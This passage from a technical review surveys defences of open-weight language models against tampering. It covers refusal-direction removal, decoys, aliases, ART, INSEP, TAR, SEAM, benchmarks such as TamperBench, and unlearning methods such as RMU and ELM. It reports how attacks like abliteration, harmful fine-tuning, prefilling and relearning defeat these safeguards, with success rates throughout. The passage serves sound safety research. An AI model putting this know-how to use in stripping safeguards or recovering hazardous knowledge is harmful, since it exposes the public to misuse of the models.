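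The formula also shows a drawback of adding decoys. If their combined strength is B, the k-th strongest can have a strength of at most B/√k. Protecting against sixteen directions therefore leaves each decoy with at most a quarter of the strength that a single one could have. In a separate experiment, Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of decoy groups from one to four. The success rate of the one-direction attack rose from 10% to 27%, while that of the sixteen-direction attack fell from 5% to 2%.

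In other tests, attackers tried to find the rewired neurons and switch them off. This restored only part of the original vulnerability, because the decoys also distort the estimate used in the search.

### Aliases

In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that random substitutes, called aliases, replace the activations that lead to refusal. Truong also corrects the matrices that read from the stream to match, which keeps the model's behaviour roughly the same.

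After the attack, Llama-3-8B's refusal score was 2.2 points higher with the defence than without it. Gemma-2-9B's was 14.7 points higher, but the defence also damaged Gemma's abilities more than Llama's. In the workshop version, *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, Truong presents the Gemma result as the largest gain among the defences tested. The August version adds that Gemma still produced harmful outputs about as often as it did without the defence, so the extra refusals did little to make the model safer.

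### Training against the attack

Kuo and colleagues' abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) simulates the attack during training. It estimates a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the weights so that the model becomes worse at producing harmful answers after the removal but still refuses when unaltered.

ART reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 49% on Google's Gemma3-1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1-8B. It also made Gemma refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Kuo and colleagues present ART as an initial approach that developers can combine with other safeguards.

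They re-estimated the direction from each protected model, but the attack was still the kind that ART trains against. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested ART against other kinds of attack. The paper compares seven defences, including its own, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harm scores, from 0 to 1, come from a classifier that rates how far the model complied with harmful requests. The last column shows how many answers addressed the question.

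| Defence | Harm, one direction | Harm, several directions | Harm, automated search | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 99% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 97% |
| Aliases | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 53% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 99.5% |

ART helped most against the kind of attack it had simulated. It helped much less against the automated search, and the model was more vulnerable with ART than without it when several directions were removed. The aliases seem to have kept harm low partly by breaking the model, since only about half of its answers addressed the question. The comparison doesn't include decoys, which came out too late.

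INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues propose, trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction that the attacker would estimate. It reduces the quantity

(difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances),

where the averages and variances are positions along that direction. If the averages are 10 units apart and each group has a variance of 4, the result is 100/8, or 12.5. If training brings them to within 1 unit with the same variances, it falls to 0.125. At each step, the program selects the requests that are easiest to tell apart and trains small added matrices to bring them closer together. Other parts of the training objective preserve the original model's refusals and harmless answers.

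INSEP had the best average result across the eight models, but Brugere and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark. Most of the attacker's prompts came from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts, although the researchers report that the defence held when they used a separate collection. They did not test an attacker who optimises the direction on the protected model instead of calculating it from averages.

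### What the attackers did not try

In the table below, "not tested" means that none of the papers discussed here reports a test. Other researchers may have tried the attack.

| Defence | One direction, estimated from the protected model | Several directions | Direction from an earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer refusals | Refusals mostly survived | Not tested | Not tested |
| Varied openings | More refusals survived | Not tested | Not tested |
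| Refusal spread over neurons | Worked on Llama, failed on Qwen | Not tested | Not tested |
| Decoys | Worked against the first estimate, much less against repeated ones | Much weaker against sixteen | Excluded |
| Aliases | Little benefit, or many broken answers | Low harm, but many broken answers | Not tested |
| ART | Worked partly | Made Qwen2.5-7B more vulnerable | Not tested |
| INSEP | Harm stayed low on Qwen2.5-7B | Harm stayed low on Qwen2.5-7B | Not tested |

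The last column matters because attackers often have an earlier version. Muhamed and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't have the original model, yet they suggest hosting platforms could add decoys to models made by other people. If the original is already public, the attacker can ignore the protected copy and attack the original. The defence makes more sense for a new model whose developer never releases an unprotected version.

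Even then, an attacker could find the direction in a version of the model from an earlier training stage. Labunets compared the public versions of OLMo-2-1B, from the base model to the finished chat model. Removing the estimated direction had almost no effect on the base model, which rarely refused anyway. From the first version with refusal training onwards, the estimated directions were closely aligned with the finished model's.

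OLMo had none of these defences, so the experiment doesn't show that an old direction would work on a protected model. An old direction would probably work against decoys, because they leave the original refusal mechanism in place. Training the model to give longer refusals might offer more protection, because it changes how the model refuses.

### A hidden direction is still a weakness

Decoys make the refusal direction harder to estimate, but the model still depends on it to refuse. A stronger defence would make refusal independent of any small set of directions, so that even an attacker who knew the best ones to remove could not disable refusal without ruining the model.

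A low success rate against one estimated direction could mean either that the direction is well hidden or that refusal no longer depends on it. To tell which, researchers could give the attacker the original model and everything the defender knows about its refusal direction. The attacker would then optimise a set of directions on the protected model, remove one, two, four and so on, and measure harmful answers and general ability each time. If the model kept refusing until its general ability collapsed, refusal would not depend on a small set of directions. If it began to answer harmful requests after a few removals and otherwise worked normally, the defence would only have hidden the directions. Removing sixteen directions would not necessarily do much damage, since they are about 0.4% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3-8B's residual stream.

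The tests of longer refusals come closest to providing this evidence, because candidate directions that removed more refusals also tended to do more damage to the model's abilities. But these tests removed only one direction at a time. Brugere and colleagues also cite research that found several independent refusal directions in ordinary models, so a defence that neutralises the most obvious direction can still leave others for an attacker to exploit.

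A model whose refusals did not depend on any small set of directions might still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. The harm score was 0.73 without a defence and ranged from 0.71 to 0.79 across the seven defences, which included ART, aliases and INSEP.

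## Can training make safeguards survive tampering?

In tamper-resistant training, the developer keeps the architecture unchanged and searches for weights that are hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. An attacker has no extra layer to delete or pair of matrices to merge, because the protection is in the same weights the model uses for everything else.

### How TAR trains against a simulated attacker

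The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. They then repeat four steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 training steps in the main experiments.
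2. Measure how much of the safeguard is left in the copy.
3. Calculate which small change to the copy's weights would restore more of the safeguard, and make that change to the original model's weights.
4. Train the original model on harmless text at the same time, so that it keeps its abilities, and discard the copy.

For dangerous knowledge, they ran this loop 750 times. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

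λ₁ × E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × R(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights that a simulated attack produces from θ, and E is the average over different attacks. T is high when the attack has made a lot of progress. R is high when the model has become worse at predicting harmless text, or when its residual-stream vectors for that text have moved away from those of the starting model. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping the model's abilities.

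In the third step, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. This is a simplification, because changing the starting weights also changes the path of the attack, but tracing that effect through 64 training steps would take too much computation. Suppose a model had a single weight of 5 and the simulated attack moved it to 3. If a weight of 3.1 would make the attacked copy safer, TAR raises the starting weight to 5.1, as though the next attack would subtract 2 again. An actual attack from 5.1 may take a different path, so the developer has to keep simulating new attacks.

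The choice of T mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, which rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but soon fell again. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use entropy. T is low when the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens of a dangerous text. Later in their training runs, the predictions stayed spread out through all 64 steps of the attack. For refusals, T is low when the copy is more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

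The biology version of TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method. "General knowledge" in the table refers to the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology.

| Safeguard | General knowledge, before attack | WMDP-Bio, before attack | WMDP-Bio, average after 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
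| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than 12 points, but its average score on hazardous biology after an attack was still only slightly above chance. That average is misleading because an attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result. Eighteen attacks left the score at 30% or lower, but four raised it to at least 60%, and the most successful reached 68%, close to the unprotected model's score.

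The refusal version was less effective. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time on average, compared with 73% for ordinary refusal training. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

Tamirisa and colleagues limit their threat model to attackers who fine-tune with a modest budget, and exclude attacks through the prompt. They report that resistance to low-rank adaptation varied. They expect that developers could fix such gaps by adding the missing attacks to the simulation.

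### Scrambled representations and models that collapse

Rosati and others introduced representation noising, or RepNoise, in 2024. It trains the model so that harmful questions and answers produce vectors resembling random noise in every layer, which should leave little useful information for fine-tuning to build on. The training does not simulate attacks. The developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that a high learning rate could defeat the safeguard. TAR's biology version starts from a similar safeguard, which pushes the vectors for dangerous text towards random ones.

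A different approach lets the attacker train the model but makes the result useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call their version SEAM. Let g be the gradient for harmful examples and g′ the gradient for harmless ones. An attacker's training step changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on harmless tasks changes by approximately

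−η(g · g′).

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, g · g′ is negative, and each step towards harmful answers raises the loss on harmless tasks, making the model worse at them. SEAM trains for this by minimising the cosine of the angle between g and g′, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. Another term in the objective trains the model to refuse. A third makes harmful answers less likely, which lengthens the attack and gives the damage more time to build up.

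On Llama-2-7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%. Weak attacks left the protected model safe, and the strongest pushed its general score below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests. After harmless fine-tuning, such as training to judge whether a sentence is positive, the protected model did as well as the original. So SEAM would suit the hospital with its discharge letters better than SpecDef or DLR-Lock, which hinder all fine-tuning.

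The formula describes one small step from the released weights. After many steps both gradients have changed, and nothing keeps them opposed. An attacker could also mix in harmless examples to preserve the model's abilities. Yuhui Wang and colleagues tested this with mixtures containing up to 20% harmful data. The protected model's harmfulness score rose only to 9.5 out of 100, compared with 76.6 for the original, and its general ability stayed intact. They did not test an attacker who optimises for one harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's other abilities, which they leave to future work.

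### What happened when others repeated the tests

An earlier version of the TAR paper, first posted in August 2024, claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The 2025 conference version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the tests undid both TAR and RepNoise. They tested the protected models the developers had released and stayed within the developers' own threat models.

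Qi and colleagues first reran three of TAR's original attacks with the original code, five times each with different random seeds. In the TAR paper, two of the three had failed completely and the third had raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the new runs, the best attempt at each attack raised the score above 60%. The original RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order. When they shuffled the examples, some attacks made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

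They then looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, the gradients were enormous at the start and the loss spiked, probably because the first few updates damaged the model. Making the early steps smaller largely removed the spike, and the model recovered most of its biology score. TAR's developers had chosen entropy to avoid a defence that works only at the beginning of an attack. This worked in their simulations, but the released model's defence still seems to have depended heavily on those first steps.

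The test of hazardous knowledge was unreliable too. The usual method gives the model a multiple-choice question and checks which answer letter it assigns the highest probability. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on this test, the same as guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any tampering. A second release fixed this but was overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

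Even harmless training data could defeat the safeguards. TAR's developers had set aside some biology text as safe for the model to retain, and fine-tuning on that text alone largely restored the hazardous knowledge. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues conclude that the information had probably remained in the weights.

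They also object to averaging results across attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the earlier TAR paper, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used low-rank adaptation, which broke the defence, so it hardly affected the average. They accept that such safeguards may still make tampering harder for some attackers or prevent accidents, and ask developers to say which benefit they claim.

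### Simulating longer attacks

If 64 simulated steps are too few, a developer can simulate more. TAR runs a new attack for every update of the original weights, so longer simulations quickly become too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, which runs one long attack, records the total change δ that it made to the weights, and reuses δ for many updates. The developer minimises

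αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ),

where L is the loss on safe answers and α sets how much weight the attacked model gets. The model should answer safely both as released and after someone adds δ to its weights.

The paper proves an upper limit on the error that comes from using a simulated attack in place of the real one. With T steps in the real attack and S in the simulation, the limit is approximately proportional to

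aT + b(T − S),

where a and b depend on how quickly the gradients change. A longer simulation reduces the second part, but the first grows with the real attack even if the developer guesses its length exactly. This is only an upper limit, so a particular defence may do better.

In tests on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, PATCHER's benefit depended heavily on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on harmful BeaverTails examples, the protected model answered 18% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench collection, compared with 56% after ordinary safety training. When the attacker used a different collection of harmful examples, the figures were 71% and 76%. The model protected with TAR answered more than 90% of requests in both tests, which was worse than ordinary safety training.

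An attacker can also train for longer than the developer expected. Zloczower and colleagues did this in 72 runs against six defences, and harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defences did not include TAR, SEAM or RepNoise, but two of them use self-destruction. One of these, CTRAP, simulates a single harmful training step and teaches the altered model to output only an error token. Under the most aggressive attack on Llama-3.1-8B, all six protected models ended within 0.013 of the unprotected model's harmfulness. Among the other runs, the one clear exception was Zephyr-7B with a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness low throughout. In several others, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which may leave an attacker with little of use.

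### TamperBench

Most developers of these defences choose their own attacks and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare. According to Casper and colleagues, papers often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences last several hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 models against the same nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data in different ways, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one disturbs its internal vectors while it runs.

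For each attack on each model, Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings. They kept the most harmful result among those that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, they would have selected some models that were too damaged to be useful. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests.

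Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. One form of jailbreak-tuning fine-tunes the model on harmful requests combined with a prompt that makes following instructions conflict with refusing. It produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when the attacker trained all the weights and 0.81 with low-rank adaptation. In a smaller test, low-rank adaptation brought Llama-3-70B to 0.93, so its size did not protect it.

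Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences, and none was clearly the best. TAR had the lowest worst-case harm, at 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the unprotected model. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the unprotected model scored 45%. Roughly 8 points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, which trains the model to keep its internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests apart, preserved general ability and reduced harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

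Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models each. TAR lowered average harm on one model, from 0.85 to 0.79, and had no effect on the other two. Two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, severely reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores and still left average harm at 0.70 or above.

A low harm score can also come from a model that no longer works. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) multiplies a model's safety by its general ability every 100 steps of an attack and averages the results. TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of eleven models, while an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316. During the attacks, the TAR model got about 92% of the hazardous biology questions wrong. Random guessing would get 75% wrong, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers.

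### Attacks that skip the training

Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM and TAR against two attacks that involve no training: removing a refusal direction and writing the beginning of the model's answer. They report that attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table shows the effect of removing a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Harmful requests | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
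|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. With one variant, chosen in advance using other requests, the success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. With ten, it was at least 70% on all three. The results for TAR are less certain. It already answered 29% of HarmBench requests before the attack, well above the range in the summary, and another table in the same paper gives a rate of 77% after the attack. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own version of TAR with only 4 to 16 simulated steps, to limit refusals of harmless requests.

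Writing the beginning of the model's answer had little effect on the 8B models by itself, but it helped attackers with smaller ones. For the 3B Llama with SEAM, the success rate on BeaverTails was 3% without an attack, 41% after removing a refusal direction, and 80% when the attacker also wrote the beginning of the answer. These results led Kuo and colleagues to propose ART.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, found the same weakness in three other models: Qwen3.5-9B, a Llama-3.2-1B with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its original training. The researchers combined malicious instructions with a prewritten start to the answer, and separately disabled refusal inside the model. Harmful answers increased substantially. SafeLM's result is notable because most developers add safety only at the end of training.

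SEAM makes a model self-destruct when an attacker repeatedly updates it along the harmful gradient. Removing a refusal direction doesn't involve following that gradient, so it should not trigger the collapse.

### Attacks left out of the simulation

Some resistance carries over to attacks that resemble the simulated ones. Yuhui Wang and colleagues built a version of SEAM from seven of the 14 categories in BeaverTails and attacked it with examples from the other seven. Its harmfulness score never exceeded 12 out of 100, while the unprotected model's reached 80. A defence can also hold when the same attack continues for longer. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) strengthens models against attackers who prune the neurons that matter most for safety. When the attacker pruned for three times as many rounds, the success rate ended between 25% and 39% on four models, compared with 71% to 81% without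 the defence.

A defence that works against a weak attack can fail against a stronger one. In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues tuned the defence Booster against a deliberately weak form of fine-tuning, with few steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster reduced harm from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack raised harm to at least 0.82 for every defence and model in that experiment, even though the developer had chosen each defence's settings by automated search.

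Attacks of a different kind from those TAR simulates work best. This may be because TAR's objective scores only the weights that its simulated fine-tuning runs reach. Removing a refusal direction may change the weights in a way that none of those runs did, so any protection against it is a side effect. TAR did provide some protection in Kuo's tests, but it also reduced the model's general ability, which makes it hard to tell whether the refusals were more robust or the model was just less capable.

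An inserted layer fails for the simpler reason that an attacker can delete it. Anyone who understands the pair in *Gradient Immunity* knows before trying that deleting it will restore the original model exactly. TAR and SEAM can't be undone this way. The attacker has to search for settings that work, may have to pay for dozens of failed runs, and may end up with a model that has permanently lost some of its general knowledge. These difficulties are real, but the attacks on TAR and SEAM show that they can be small.

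A trained defence is also easier to repair than a separable layer. Better training can close a gap in the simulated attacks, but it cannot stop someone from deleting the layer. Tamirisa and colleagues patched some of TAR's weaknesses this way. No theorem rules out a trained defence that would survive every affordable attack, but each repair protects only models released after it.

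## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only hide it?

A model trained to refuse still holds the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker who gets past the refusals can obtain it. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge from the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who introduced the WMDP tests in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that even if a prompt tricked an unlearned model into cooperating, the model would lack the knowledge to help.

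Whether unlearning removes knowledge or just makes it harder to reach matters much more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because an attacker can search the open weights for whatever the unlearning left behind.

### Two ways to make a model forget

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text. The forget set contains text on the dangerous subject, such as research papers on enhancing pathogens. The retain set contains ordinary text on which the model should behave as before.

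RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) scrambles the model's internal vectors for hazardous text. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u. If h is the vector at that layer in the model under training, and h₀ is the vector in the original model, training minimises

‖h(f) − cu‖² + β‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²,

as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sets out. Here f is text from the forget set and r is text from the retain set. The number c sets the length of the target vector, and β sets how strongly training protects ordinary text.

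Suppose the vectors had only two components and cu were (6, 8). Training would push the vectors for a passage about a virus and another about a toxin towards (6, 8), so the later layers would receive nearly the same input for both. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

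ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, changes the output probabilities instead. It relies on the fact that a model predicts different words after a prompt that describes the writer as an expert than after one that describes a novice. For each possible next token t, the new probability should be proportional to

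P(t) × (P(t | novice) / P(t | expert))^η,

where η sets the strength of the change. Suppose only two tokens are possible: a correct technical term with a probability of 60%, and a vague word with 40%. After the expert prompt the probabilities are 80% and 20%, and after the novice prompt they are 30% and 70%. With η = 1, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.225 for the technical term and 0.4 × 0.7/0.2 = 1.4 for the vague word. Scaled to add up to 100%, that makes 14% and 86%.

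The developer trains small added matrices until the model produces such probabilities without either prompt. A second part of the objective keeps the probabilities for harmless text the same. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 71% to 32%, while the MMLU score fell only from 64% to 62%.

RMU's objective is defined on internal vectors and ELM's on output probabilities, but neither measures whether the facts are still in the weights. A model could satisfy both by detecting a dangerous subject and disrupting its own answer.

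### Telling recovery from teaching

The usual check is a relearning attack, which trains the model further and tests whether the knowledge returns. If the data used in the attack contain the facts that were unlearned, a good score afterwards could mean that the attacker taught the model those facts again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. If unlearning had completely removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the resulting weights would not depend on whether the true year was 1948 or 1949. Formally, the weights and the answer would have zero mutual information.

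Nobody can directly measure whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate the measurement. They choose facts that a person could not work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on 628 of the facts and test it on 157 others. Since the model can't infer the 157 facts from the 628, any that it recovers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

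In tests of RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, the model, once retrained after unlearning, reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This result is for facts the model had learned in its original training. In one test, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material even though RMU had been made so aggressive that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

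A control experiment with invented birthdays supports this reading. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31% on the held-out ones after retraining on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods resisted retraining much better, and less than 35% of the accuracy returned. Many unlearning studies use invented facts taught this way, so they may make a method look stronger than it would be when applied to knowledge from the original training.

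The test can show that knowledge was hidden, but it cannot prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger built a partial version of this, a model that concealed some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. In the test, its accuracy on the concealed birthdays rose from 35% back to 83%.

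### What the attacker trains on

As with TAR, the attacker may not need dangerous text. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU with ordinary refusal training on the same model, Zephyr-7B. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores. The researchers scored the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, even if it would have refused to give one.

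| Protection | Before the attack | After fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | After removing directions from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) is an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely. The ten examples came from a retain set, which by design does not overlap with the hazardous material.

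Both attacks undid RMU more completely than refusal training. The attack in the last column involves no training. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, then removed the difference at each layer while the unlearned model ran. This resembles removing a refusal direction, and it brought back everything RMU had suppressed. They also describe a version for attackers who lack the original model. RMU protected knowledge better than refusal training when the researchers tried to read answers directly from the intermediate layers, so the two methods hide knowledge differently.

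Harmless text also varies in how well it restores forgotten knowledge, and its form may matter more than its subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the names of fictional authors. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about those authors or on questions about different authors' names, phrased like the forgotten ones. In one setting, the other facts restored nothing, while the similarly phrased questions restored forgotten names within a few updates.

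Yoon and colleagues suppressed this effect by rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning. But they tested this on facts about invented authors that the model had learned by fine-tuning, which is the case Deeb and Roger found easier. Rewording also mainly addresses attacks that train on data without the dangerous material, and an attacker can train on the material itself.

An attacker can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge by asking a different kind of question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions that require combining several facts often recover unlearned material more easily than direct questions do. A low score on direct questions may therefore mean only that unlearning has blocked the most obvious way to get the answer.

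### How many steps each method withstood

The number of training steps matters to a developer who wants to know how much work an attack takes, even if some of those steps teach the model something new. Rosati and colleagues ran the relearning attack from their SpecDef tests on nine protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B and on the untreated model. They counted the steps until each model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio, up to a limit of 510.

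The table gives the average number of steps for seven of the protected versions, or the final score where the model never reached 60%. Gradient difference is an older unlearning method that trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and ordinary text well.

| Protection | Score at the start | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
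| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 47% after 510 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | 51% after 510 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | 46% after 510 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 44% after 510 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 | 66 | 66 |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU withstood about 30 training steps, compared with 20 for a model with no protection. Judging by the averages, the researchers appear to have checked the scores every ten steps, so they could barely have detected a smaller difference. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, lasted about 66 steps.

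TAR looks far stronger at the lowest learning rate. After 510 steps, its score had risen by only about two points, while the untreated model had passed 60% in 93 steps. A developer who tested only this rate could report that TAR withstands more than 500 steps of fine-tuning, even though an attacker would choose a higher rate and finish in 66 steps.

Much of the difference comes from how far the weights move. With AdamW, the optimiser in these tests, each weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step. A weight can therefore move by roughly 0.0005 in 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 and roughly 0.0007 in 66 steps at 0.00001, so the slow attack stopped before the weights had moved as far as in the successful one. Distance doesn't explain everything, though, because RMU failed within about 0.0003 at the higher rate but was still just below 60% after 0.0005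 at the lower one.

Unequal numbers of steps can also distort comparisons of training data. Yoon and colleagues re-examined a benchmark in which text on the forgotten subject had been the most effective. The benchmark used one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets got more steps. Yoon's team gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way. Meaningless filler text then restored Harry Potter answers about as well as Harry Potter text did.

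NPO-SAM is meant to make the knowledge harder to recover. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ordinary NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights can reverse the unlearning. NPO-SAM trains the model to stay unlearned even under the most damaging small change to the weights. In Rosati's tests, this added only three training steps to the number needed to recover the knowledge at the middle learning rate, and 17 at the highest.

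These step counts do not show whether the knowledge was still there. The untreated model started at only 48%, so even it had to learn something to reach 60%, whether new facts or just how to handle the questions. Deeb and Roger object to using relearning time to test for removal because it lacks a baseline. We can't tell whether 30 steps is fast without knowing how long a model that never had the knowledge would take.

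### One step of harmless biology

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence that unlearned knowledge remains in the model. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eleven attacks. One attack, a single weight update on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology, raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update on harmless text seems unlikely to have taught the model that much about dangerous biology.

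The most effective tampering attack raised RMU's score from 26% to 57% and ELM's from 24% to 71%, the same score the unprotected model reached. Che and colleagues say they limited their fine-tuning attacks to 16 steps, although their appendix lists a few with 25 or 50. Attacks through the prompt were much weaker and raised ELM's score only to 38%, so someone who tested ELM only by asking it questions would have thought it fairly secure.

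TAR resisted the attacks best, with a score of 36% after the strongest one. But it scored 1.2 out of ten on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original model, and often struggled to write fluent text. Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" for that reason. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise does not count a model as robust in relearning tests if its other abilities have collapsed.

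### Copying the model into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, included a baseline that most relearning tests lack, a model that never learned the knowledge being removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the baseline, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the baseline's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the outputs matched almost perfectly and, judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean.

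When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the one that had once known the language learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The knowledge had stayed in the original model's weights without showing in its outputs, and training a new model to copy those outputs did not transfer it.

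A developer normally has no model that never saw the dangerous material, so Lee and colleagues next made imperfect substitutes by applying RMU or one of two other unlearning methods to a model. They distilled each substitute into a new network of the same design. The new network relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on that skill. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the aim was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. RMU had already damaged addition and subtraction, and distillation cannot repair that damage.

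Training a whole new network is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned weights without discarding them and then repairs the model by distillation. If θ is the unlearned weights and N is random noise, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN.

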